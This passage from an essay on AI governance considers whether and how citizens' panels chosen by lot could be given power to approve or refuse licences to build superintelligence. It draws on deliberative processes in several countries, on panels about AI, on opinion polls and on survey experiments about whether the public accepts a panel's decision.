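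The government also limited the question to reactors 5 and 6, and didn't ask whether South Korea should use nuclear power. As a candidate, Moon had talked of including reactors 3 and 4 in the deliberation, but the government left them out because they were more than 90% complete. Anti-nuclear groups wanted extra places for young people and for residents near the plants, but the government refused. It limited the process to three months to avoid delaying its next electricity plan.

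The money already spent may have influenced the members. The Dissolve's essay accuses the nuclear industry of exploiting the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what it has already cost. Other critics said the government had pushed members towards a no by stopping work before they met. Nobody tested either claim. Members who wanted to finish these two reactors but rely less on nuclear power weren't necessarily confused, since finishing a reactor costs less than building a new one. But they might have answered differently before construction started. A panel on superintelligence should therefore meet before a developer has spent billions on the system.

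The order of decisions in South Korea is worth copying, however. A regulator had already judged the reactors safe enough to build, and the panel then considered whether the country wanted them. This order matches the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in, and it means a panel doesn't have to settle a technical dispute. The comparison is limited because the Korean regulator could draw on decades of experience with reactors, while nobody has operated a superintelligence.

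Moon's promise did not bind his successors. By January 2026 South Korea's electricity plan included new reactors, and 61.9% of respondents in a poll reported by Asia Economy wanted to go ahead with them. Public opinion may have changed since 2017, and if so, a democratic government was entitled to change course. But if a panel's refusal to authorize superintelligence rested only on a president's promise, it might end when that president left office.

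A credible promise may also improve deliberation. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compared two Korean panels on nuclear energy and concluded that deliberation works better when members can expect the government to accept the outcome. According to Kim's *Ministry of Industry*, the chair of a later Korean process on spent nuclear fuel resigned in 2020 and called the public debate half-hearted, a description the ministry rejected.

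### France and the meaning of "without filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French climate convention in April 2019. According to *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020), he promised to submit its most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament. In its report, the convention took "without filter" to mean that nobody would reword or adapt the proposals. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals with help from lawyers and technical advisers.

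Macron could choose which proposals to send to parliament, but he couldn't make it pass them. A committee of the Assemblée nationale (2021) invited members of the convention to speak about the resulting climate bill, but legislators were free to amend it. The convention's members had also asked for referendums on two changes to the constitution and on a law against ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment. They had approved the constitutional changes by 76% and 85%, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*, but no referendum took place. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) calls the convention a cautionary tale about a state making a promise it cannot keep.

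People still disagree about how many of the proposals were implemented. European Alternatives, a civil society group, counted only 15 that had been effectively implemented by the time of the 2021 climate law, about a tenth of the total. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% as written and another 51% in modified form. The study's later date may explain part of the difference, but the definition of implementation matters more. The total is 71% if modified proposals count, but only 20% under the members' understanding of "without filter".

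Averchenkova and colleagues consider the convention more influential than people generally assume, partly because some of its ideas were new to the established political debate. But they found that the government preferred proposals that used incentives to those that used regulation. A government that treated a superintelligence panel the same way might subsidise safety research but drop the panel's proposal for mandatory inspections.

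Partial implementation is especially dangerous when a panel has given conditional approval. The French members thought their measures made sense only as a package. Suppose a panel approved superintelligence on five conditions and the government adopted three. By the usual count, the government would have implemented most of the recommendations, but the panel would not have approved what it was doing. The law should therefore treat the approval as a refusal unless every condition is in force.

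France's second national convention, on the end of life, finished in 2023. CESE, the advisory council that organised both conventions, had again chosen the members by lot, and about three-quarters of them voted to allow assisted dying. Macron promised a bill by the end of that summer, but the National Assembly did not pass the law until July 2026. The vote was 291 to 241, after the Senate had rejected the law three times, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026).

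The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August with some reservations. Macron said the decision completed an "exemplary" democratic debate (RTL, *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions*, 2026). The law appeared in the official journal on 19 August (RTL, *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français*, 2026). It lets seriously ill adults who meet five conditions take a lethal drug, which they must normally administer themselves (24matins, *Aide à mourir*, 2026).

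It is hard to say how much the convention contributed, because the law was also one of Macron's commitments for his second term. The convention's members were clearly less divided than the National Assembly, where only 55% of those voting for or against supported the law. But the legislators had three years to work out their own conditions, and a court then checked the result. Approval of superintelligence should face at least as many obstacles.

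### British Columbia's automatic referendum

In 2004 the government of British Columbia, in Canada, asked an assembly of 160 citizens to study the province's voting system and promised in advance to hold a referendum on any new system they recommended. Irish governments, by contrast, keep the choice of whether to hold a referendum. The assembly proposed a new system, which won 57.7% of the vote in May 2005. It needed 60%, so the old system stayed.

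Supporters could fairly complain that a clear majority had lost, but when the government held a second referendum on the same system in 2009, support fell to about 39%. A 57.7% majority had disappeared within four years. The two campaigns differed, so the drop doesn't prove that the first majority was shallow, but it is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for a decision that nobody can reverse. The politicians chose the threshold, though, and a government that wanted superintelligence could choose a low one.

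Taiwan's experience suggests that a successful referendum may not stop a determined government. In 2018 voters rejected the government's policy of phasing out nuclear power by 2025. Huang and colleagues report that the government continued with the phase-out, then changed the law so that referendums no longer took place on the same day as general elections. Civic groups expected this to lower turnout and make proposals harder to pass. An automatic referendum on superintelligence would need a law that fixed the date, the threshold and the consequences before the panel met.

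### Mongolia's compulsory deliberative poll

In February 2017 Mongolia passed a Law on Deliberative Polling, which requires parliament to hold a poll before it changes certain parts of the constitution concerning parliament, the president or the prime minister. The law also covers some local projects and the planning of some public spaces, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*.

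*Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* (Odonkhuu, 2017) describes a process in which parliament had to consult a panel. Parliament chose the themes and appointed a council of eight, which wrote the questions and nominated the experts. After the poll, the council sent recommendations to parliament, which could change or reject them.

The first poll, in April 2017, had little trouble recruiting people. The national statistics office chose 1,568 households at random and interviewed someone in 1,515 of them. It invited 785 of those people to the capital, and 669 came for the whole weekend. Multiplying the two response rates gives about 82%, so the people who came were much less self-selected than the members of a typical assembly.

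Support for adding an upper house to parliament fell from 61% to 30%. In *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017) report that members came to doubt that a second chamber would provide effective oversight, partly because the same parties would control both chambers. Support for limiting presidents to a single six-year term also fell, from 61.5% to 41%, while support for letting the prime minister appoint and dismiss ministers rose from 57% to 73%.

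Parliament amended the constitution in November 2019. It followed the panel on two of these three points, creating no upper house and giving the prime minister power over ministers, but departed from it on the third by limiting presidents to a single six-year term (Odonkhuu, 2020, *Mongolia’s Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms*). Legislators may have had good reasons to depart from the poll, since more than two years of negotiation and public consultation had passed by then, but the law gave panel members no way to stop them.

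Odonkhuu mainly criticised the role of the ruling party, which held 65 of the 76 seats with 45% of the vote. It could change the constitution without any other party's support, and it chose the poll's themes and appointed the whole council. He also accused the organisers of using leading questions and an unbalanced briefing. Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that two of the questions he quoted weren't in the questionnaire, and that the briefing listed arguments for and against every proposal side by side. Both had an interest in defending the poll, since Fishkin invented the method and Zandanshatar had proposed the law in parliament. But the panel rejected ideas that each of the two main parties had favoured, which suggests that politicians couldn't easily steer it.

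Mongolia's parliament later got around the poll requirement. The requirement was set by ordinary law, which can't reliably restrain a legislature able to rewrite it. In August 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down a limit on how many ministers could also sit in parliament. On 24 August parliament changed the rules for amending the constitution so that it could carry out the court's judgment, and the next day it deleted the limit from the constitution. The timeline in *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* (Odonkhuu 2023) leaves no time for a poll between the two votes.

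The second national poll, in February 2023, led to a dispute over what its members had supported. Odonkhuu says most of the 795 members opposed frequent changes to the constitution, but officials presented their answers as support for another amendment. For example, members supported increasing parliament's capacity to represent citizens, and officials took this to mean adding seats. *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, instead reports that 82% of members with an opinion supported a larger parliament. In May 2023 parliament passed an amendment to expand from 76 seats to 126. To avoid this kind of dispute, a panel on superintelligence should vote on the exact text of the permission.

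### Permanent councils in East Belgium and Paris

All these panels needed a government or parliament to start them. But in 2019 East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, created a permanent citizens' council that can start citizens' assemblies itself. The council's 24 members are chosen by lot, serve for 18 months and select the assemblies' topics. The regional parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects.

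In Ireland, the government could keep AI off the agenda by not calling an assembly. A council like East Belgium's could call one even if the government didn't want it to. Parliament would still make the decision, though, and would only have to explain it afterwards. East Belgium is also far too small to show how a national government would react if a council took up a subject the government wanted to avoid.

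Paris has a permanent assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lot, who can draft a citizens' bill with city councillors. The council adopted the first such bill, on homelessness, in 2024. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) say in the series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that this joint drafting produces more durable policies, but it is too early to know whether the policies will last. Claudia Chwalisz, who wrote about Paris for the series, founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

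Joint drafting could prevent a rewrite like the one made to the Irish proposal on care, because politicians would have to raise objections while members were still there to answer. But it would also give politicians close to the AI industry an early chance to weaken the assembly's conditions. An assembly on superintelligence would be safer if members voted on their conditions first and worked with legislators only on the legal language.

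### Why panels can rarely make law

Most constitutions name the bodies that can make law, and those bodies seldom include a panel chosen by lot. France's constitution lets the people exercise sovereignty through their representatives and by referendum, and forbids any section of the people to claim that power for itself. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Such rules protect voters' ability to remove the people who govern them, the accountability that Landa and Pevnick think panels lack. A country could amend its constitution to give a panel power, but this would usually require the agreement of the politicians who would lose some of their own power.

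Giving a panel legal power over a licence is easier than giving it power over a law. Legislatures already let regulators license reactors and medicines, and they could forbid a regulator to license superintelligence without a panel's approval. Legislators would still make the law, and the panel's approval would be one of the conditions for granting a licence under it.

This may not satisfy every court. In the United States, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint officials who exercise significant federal authority, so a panel chosen by lottery with the final say on a licence would probably face a legal challenge. The challenge would be weaker if the panel's refusal only delayed the decision or sent it to Congress.

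### Powers that could attach to a licence

| Power | Effect of a refusal | Closest example | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The government gives its reasons and may go ahead | East Belgium | Give weak reasons |
| Required step | Parliament may go ahead once the panel has met | Mongolia | Change the law or reinterpret the answer |
| Delaying veto | Parliament may go ahead after a fixed period or further votes | The French Senate on assisted dying, though it is an elected body | Wait |
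| Automatic referendum | The existing rule stays, with no public vote | British Columbia | Set a low threshold or a convenient date |

A duty to respond would be too weak by itself, since the government could publish its reasons and issue the licence on the same day. The duty would still be a useful addition to the other powers, because written reasons give opponents something specific to challenge.

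Making the panel a required step would let outsiders enforce the process. If a regulator issued a licence before the panel had met, a court could cancel it, much as the French court suspended permission to grow GM maize in 1998. But the court could check only whether the panel had met, so a government could still proceed after the panel voted against it, as Mongolia's parliament did with the presidential term.

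A delaying veto would do more. If a refusal blocked the licence for two years, for example, opponents would have time to organise and researchers would have time to resolve doubts about safety. A temporary refusal also needs less authority than a permanent one, as argued earlier. The delay would have to apply to building the system, not only selling it, or the developer could use the two years to finish the work. The veto would be least effective against a government that had planned for the wait, and governments under pressure from foreign competitors would be tempted to abolish it.

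In British Columbia, the assembly's recommendation for change automatically triggered a referendum, while a recommendation to keep the old system would have ended the matter. Under the same rule for superintelligence, a panel's approval would lead to a referendum, and its refusal would leave the prohibition in place. In the United States, Congress would have to vote instead of the public.

These powers could be combined. The law would prohibit superintelligence without a licence. A regulator would first have to accept the developer's evidence of safety, and a panel would then consider the exact terms of the licence. If the panel refused, nobody could issue the licence for two years. If it approved, the licence would still need a referendum or a vote in parliament, and any change to the panel's conditions would cancel its approval.

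Such a law would need better protection than Mongolia's. Requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it would help only where the constitution lets one parliament bind the next and the ruling party lacks the seats to repeal it alone. Writing the law's requirement into a treaty would make it harder to remove quietly, because other governments would have reason to object, though less if they were also trying to build superintelligence.

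## What citizens' panels on AI have been asked and have answered

Citizens' panels have so far considered how people should use AI, what safeguards governments should require and how companies should design their products. A law could require a panel's approval before a company received a licence to build superintelligence, but no government, company or university appears to have asked a panel whether to permit it. The global assembly that Landemore has proposed would consider a question close to that one.

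| Panel | Members | Subject | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should treat users | Company rules |
| Meta and Stanford, October 2024 | About 1,000 in five countries | How personal and humanlike AI agents should be | Company rules |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people | Legal safeguards |
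| Stanford and six companies, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | What AI agents should do, and under what controls | Uses and company rules |
| US public assembly | 40 | Risky uses of AI and responsibility for harm | Uses and legal safeguards |
| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 | How AI should develop in Europe | Uses and government policy |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | Issues the members chose | Uses and safeguards |
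| Edinburgh, spring 2026 | 99, not a random panel | Skills, infrastructure, health data and public oversight | Government policy |

The Irish youth juries came closest to a refusal when they supported a moratorium on new data centres. But a company could meet the environmental conditions the juries set and still build superintelligence.

### Deliberative polls with AI companies

Meta held a forum in 2023 to find out what principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes its four separate deliberative polls, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from opt-in online panels, and 1,545 took part in the forum over a weekend. Participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Software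 ran the groups, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who hadn't spoken. A control group of 1,108 people only answered the surveys.

| Share who agreed, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Chatbots repeat biases in their training data | 48% → 51% | 56% → 60% | 53% → 64% | 57% → 69% |
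| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |

Participants came to like AI more, but they also became more aware of its faults and less willing to let companies use their data without telling them. So a panel that grows more favorable to AI may still want stricter rules for it.

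Chang and colleagues are too confident in applying the results to each country's whole population. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. YouGov weighted the answers by traits such as age and education, but that can't fully correct for an unusual interest in AI. People who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious, so a sample with too few of them would have made the public look keener on AI than it was.

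The next forum took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants wanted AI agents (systems that can act on a user's behalf) to remember earlier conversations and fit the local culture. They also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. As in 2023, they preferred options that kept users informed and gave them control.

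In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *People Shaping AI* that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. One of the forum's two guiding questions was where users see the most value in AI agents, which leaves little room for anyone who doesn't want them.

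Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law covered measures a legislature could enact. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes sessions on AI in work, healthcare and housing, and on the legal duties of companies that make and use AI. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not chatbots, so the poll had even less to do with superintelligence than Meta's forums did.

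### Assemblies in the United States, Belgium and Switzerland

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence brought together 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states for eight days of video meetings. Zhang (2024), who organised it, writes in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that members heard eight computer scientists and ethicists discuss systems that use health records, face images, browsing histories and administrative data. Most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm.

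By the end, nearly all the panelists felt able to explain what AI is and does. That is encouraging, but a panel on superintelligence would need to judge disputed predictions about a system nobody has built.

Belgium's government held a citizens' panel on AI while the country chaired the Council of the European Union, and drew 60 people from 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). Over three weekends, the panel considered how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years. The organisers asked for a broad "vision" instead of detailed recommendations because they expected technical advice to go out of date quickly.

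The panel's nine messages included calls for AI to help workers without replacing them, for humans to stay involved in its decisions, and for Europe to lead the way to global agreements. The Belgian Presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), also gives the members' average answers to a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

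| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The last result is odd, because the members warned in their own text of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they thought good policy could prevent the losses. The organisers acknowledge that the figures apply only to these 60 people.

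Petit and Oleart observed the panel and strongly criticised it in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). They point out that the organisers took the development of AI for granted in their questions, so members had no real opportunity to reject it. The organisers provided no briefing material at the start and relied on demonstrations of 15 AI applications and a reading list that included books by a president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind. The more than 40 experts included no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. After members heavily criticised AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed their choice of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

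That change makes the rise in trust hard to interpret. Members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have responded to friendlier speakers. The questionnaire can't show which, because members completed it only at the beginning and end.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly built support for existing policy, which they think big technology companies had shaped. This is only partly convincing, because the members called AI monopolies unsustainable and suggested a tax on robots. According to Press Club, they also worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, which they thought EU policy didn't address sufficiently. But they weren't free to consider whether AI development should continue. One member wrote in a poem that "the genie is out of the bottle, a world without AI is gone", and the panel could criticise only how companies and governments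 were developing it.

The Swiss assembly gave its members more freedom to choose the subject. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva and wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 completed a survey and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers selected 40 by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political position, but not for opinions about AI, which the survey had also covered.

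The members chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent audit body and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. In the survey, 63% had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, yet the members didn't choose this as one of their issues. An assembly with an open agenda may never discuss superintelligence, even if many of its members worry about it.

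On average, the Swiss members said they viewed AI more favourably by the end. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but EPFL had a stake in the outcome. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, one of the organisers, gave the introductory talk on AI, and the members later asked for long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. The proposal may be sensible, but a panel on superintelligence should get its main briefing from people who don't stand to gain from its answer.

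The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting in Edinburgh in 2026 of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Their report urges the British government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The meeting was not itself a citizens' assembly. Its recommendation shows some demand for one among people already involved in the subject, but not what a random sample of the public would say.

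### The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Participants voted online on short statements and could add their own. The sample was meant to resemble the population, but participants weren't chosen by civic lottery and didn't discuss the statements with each other, so the exercise was closer to an opinion survey than to a mini-public. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. Landemore says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.

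OpenAI's programme that year, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop methods of consulting the public. Each team built its own prototype, so the use of random selection and discussion varied, and no single panel gave OpenAI an answer.

Neither exercise led to regular public control over the companies' models. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. A small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and Claude, but without a public process like the one in 2023.

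In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. All of them already used Claude, and they talked to the interviewer, not to each other. A company can learn from such interviews what its customers hope for, but people who avoid AI also have a stake in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

### What happened to the answers

Companies had considerable control over the panels on their own products. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, all of which had many Meta users. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and Stanford directed the method, which gave some protection against bias, but nobody outside Meta could make the company follow the results. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta said the forum was designed to complement expert advice.

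A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real", although it was still working out how to use such input in its decisions. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford planned calls to update past participants. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists only what participants thought and names no product or policy that Meta changed.

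Some of the results are specific enough for outsiders to check against Meta's practice. In 2023, majorities of participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States ended up opposing using past conversations without telling the user. Meta could publish each result next to its current practice and explain any difference. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the forum had caused a change, since companies also have business and sometimes legal reasons to tell users how a product uses their data.

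Governments and universities haven't clearly done better. The Belgian members presented their messages to politicians, companies and a charitable foundation in May 2024, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). A foreign ministry official had guaranteed that their work would reach politicians, a much weaker commitment than promising a response. The Swiss organisers were still exploring how to use their assembly's proposals when they published them. A research team ran the US assembly, and Zhang afterwards urged federal agencies to consider holding their own. She also wanted public funding to keep such assemblies independent of companies.

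Ordinary government consultations have had similar problems. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined calls for comments on AI policy that drew 510 responses in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. It found little sign that officials had responded to what people said. A randomly selected panel would at least include people who don't usually answer such calls, but officials can ignore it just as easily.

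### Opinion polls on slowing or stopping AI

Most Americans want a more cautious approach to AI, but the polls differ on how cautious. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both positions. Those respondents could reasonably want a pause now and slow development later, but a panel deciding on a licence would have to choose between the two.

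Respondents to more recent polls also favour caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half the voters said AI was moving too fast. Both this poll and the Future of Life Institute's came from groups that campaign on AI, so their questions should be read carefully, but the answers are still worth considering.

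These findings don't show that a briefed panel would refuse superintelligence. AI came last of the 13 issues in Gold's poll, so many respondents may have given it little thought. *Deliberative Polling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people know little about human-level AI. A panel would hear both the possible downsides of a long pause and why some experts fear superintelligence, so its members could become more or less willing to permit it.

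Participants in the Meta, Belgian and Swiss panels all came to view AI more favourably, but this may not mean that a panel on superintelligence would become more willing to authorize it. The three panels dealt mainly with present or near-term uses, and several of their hosts wanted AI to succeed. Someone might trust today's AI more after learning that a chatbot can save a teacher hours of paperwork, and still vote against building a superintelligence because they don't know whether anyone could control it.

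Whether most Americans would still want a pause after deliberating also depends on how far opinion shifts. In Meta's forum, the share of Americans with a positive view of AI rose by less than five points. A shift of that size would reduce the 64% who want a pause to about 59%, still a clear majority. But South Korean support for nuclear weapons fell by 19 points during deliberation. A similar fall in support for a pause would leave only 45% in favour, while a 19-point rise would bring it to 83%.

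Researchers could find out more by running a deliberative poll on superintelligence itself. They could ask participants the three-option question suggested earlier, both before and after the briefing, and ask a control group the same question. Stanford's national sample for the Colorado poll had 202 participants and a control group of 273. A poll of that size could probably detect a change as large as the South Korean one, but might miss one as small as the American change in Meta's forum.

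## Whether the wider public accepts the result, and how to include more of it

A deliberative poll on superintelligence would involve a few hundred people, and everyone else would hear about it from the news, if at all. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) found in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* that 40% of people in Ireland, 45% in Finland and about half in the United States had never heard of panels of this kind. Researchers have therefore studied public acceptance mostly through experiments in which people read about an imaginary panel and judge it.

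### How people react when they lose

People who get the decision they wanted usually accept it however it came about, so the harder test is how the losers react. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then described an imaginary decision that went against each person's view. In some versions parliament or a referendum settled the matter alone. In others a citizens' assembly first made a recommendation, which parliament or the voters then followed or overruled. Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10. The estimated effects imply these averages:

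| Who decided | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum alone | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, agreeing with an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum, overruling an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The decision in the experiment went against every participant, so an assembly whose recommendation was followed had also disagreed with them. Participants still found that process fairer than one without an assembly. An assembly that sided with them but was overruled raised their fairness ratings by less than half a point on average and had no clear effect on whether they accepted the decision. It made no clear difference whether politicians or voters overruled it.

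The referendum had a larger effect than the assembly. It raised fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2, which supports the Irish practice of following an assembly with a public vote. The United States has no national referendum, so it could not get this benefit. Germann and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. Many of those people would presumably suspect a deal between the government and the AI companies if parliament decided alone.

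An experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, had a less reassuring result. Its 3,102 participants read mock newspaper articles about how the government had decided to spend €10 million on transport, then rated the fairness of the process on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with a decision made without a panel, they rated the process 0.64 points fairer when the government adopted both of a panel's recommendations and 0.64 points less fair when it adopted neither. Adopting neither also lowered their trust in the government by about a quarter of a point. Even adopting one of the two recommendations seemed to leave people less satisfied than having no panel.

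It is unclear why ignoring a panel reduced trust in the government in Flanders but not in Ireland. The Flemish participants were volunteers from a survey panel and were more educated and more interested in politics than the general population. Irish people had also seen their government ignore real assemblies, so they may have expected less. If the Flemish result is typical, a government that overruled a panel's refusal to permit superintelligence would be less trusted than one that had never convened a panel. That risk would give governments a reason to follow a panel's decision or to avoid convening one at all.

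Both experiments concerned decisions that a later government could reverse. Irish participants who considered basic income important reacted to the assembly much as the others did, which suggests that the results may hold for more important subjects. But they may not extend to superintelligence, because people who think a decision could kill their children may not care how fair the procedure was.

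### How much the outcome matters

*Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (Goldberg and Bächtiger, 2022) compared how a panel's conclusion and its design affect people's preferences. In the study, 2,039 Germans chose between pairs of imaginary panels that varied at random in size, selection method, legal power, conclusion and other features. They were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose a panel if its conclusion matched their own opinion, and about 2.5 points less likely if its decision was binding instead of advisory.

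Goldberg and colleagues used the same method with 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Making a panel binding lowered support for it by 4.1 points compared with one that advised elected officials. People also preferred panels of about 500 to panels of about 20, and majorities of 71% to majorities of 52%. These preferences are modest and don't mean that most people would reject a binding panel outright. *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism* similarly found that Norwegians tended to want a panel to have a moderate amount of influence over a ban on begging or a merger of municipalities.

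Adding politicians and other officials to the panel made people in the three countries 5.7 points more likely to choose that panel, but it would give AI companies members they already know how to lobby. A safer way to keep elected politicians involved would be to have parliament vote after the panel reports.

Serving on a panel may make people more willing to give panels power. The 264 respondents who said they had served gave panels 5.5 out of 7 as a way to involve citizens, compared with 4.8 among everyone else, and were more open to binding decisions. However, people who agree to serve probably like the idea already.

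If a panel approved superintelligence, the losers would include the 30% of Americans who want nobody ever to develop it, unless some had changed their minds. A good process might make them slightly more willing to accept the decision, but none of these experiments suggests it would make most of them content.

### Whether the members seem like ordinary people

Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people who see a panel's members as "people like them" are more supportive of both the panel and its conclusions. Outsiders may trust a panel because of this resemblance, which is a reason to let the public see who the members are, though doing so could also expose members to pressure from companies and campaigners.

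A second Irish experiment, with 1,308 people, tested how acceptance changes when an assembly is unrepresentative. The decision again went against the participants, but this time parliament always made it. An assembly that closely mirrored the population considerably raised both perceived fairness and acceptance. The benefit fell by about half when the assembly over-represented the opposing side by 5 percentage points, and disappeared at 20 points.

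In the imaginary panel described earlier, 75% of members started out worried about superintelligence, compared with 50% of the country. If that panel refused to authorize superintelligence, people who favoured the technology could reasonably object. Publishing members' initial views would therefore sometimes reduce acceptance, but an assembly that hid a 25-point bias would not deserve to be accepted.

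It is less certain that the public values the lottery itself. In a survey experiment reported in *The right kind of participation?*, Jacobs and Kaufmann found that people considered a decision more legitimate when it involved a mini-public than when it involved no participation, but no more legitimate than when participants selected themselves. But when Goldberg and colleagues had people compare panels side by side, respondents preferred random selection. Perhaps people appreciate a lottery when they see the alternative but otherwise give it little thought.

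Acceptance is also different from consent. People can accept a decision that nobody had the right to make, and Lafont's objection to blind deference would still apply even if most of the public were happy to defer.

### Sending voters the panel's reasons

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review doesn't require the public to defer to its panels, because voters can ignore their assessments. Starting in 2010, the panels wrote short statements of what voters should know about ballot measures, including arguments for and against, and the state mailed the statements to voters in its official pamphlet.

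The statements seem to have helped the people who read them. In survey research during the first campaign, voters who read a panel's statement on a proposal for longer mandatory prison sentences learned more about the proposal and were less likely to support it than voters who hadn't read the statement. The panel had opposed the proposal by a large majority, but it passed anyway, partly because many voters never read the statement. Goldberg and colleagues cite later work by Már and Gastil as evidence that mini-publics can help people outside them make informed choices.

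There is more evidence about the panel members than about the voters. Knobloch and Gastil's *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* uses data from 15 reviews in which members rated their satisfaction, how much they had learned and whether they had changed their minds. Such ratings can reveal a badly run panel, but not whether its statement was useful to the voters who read it.

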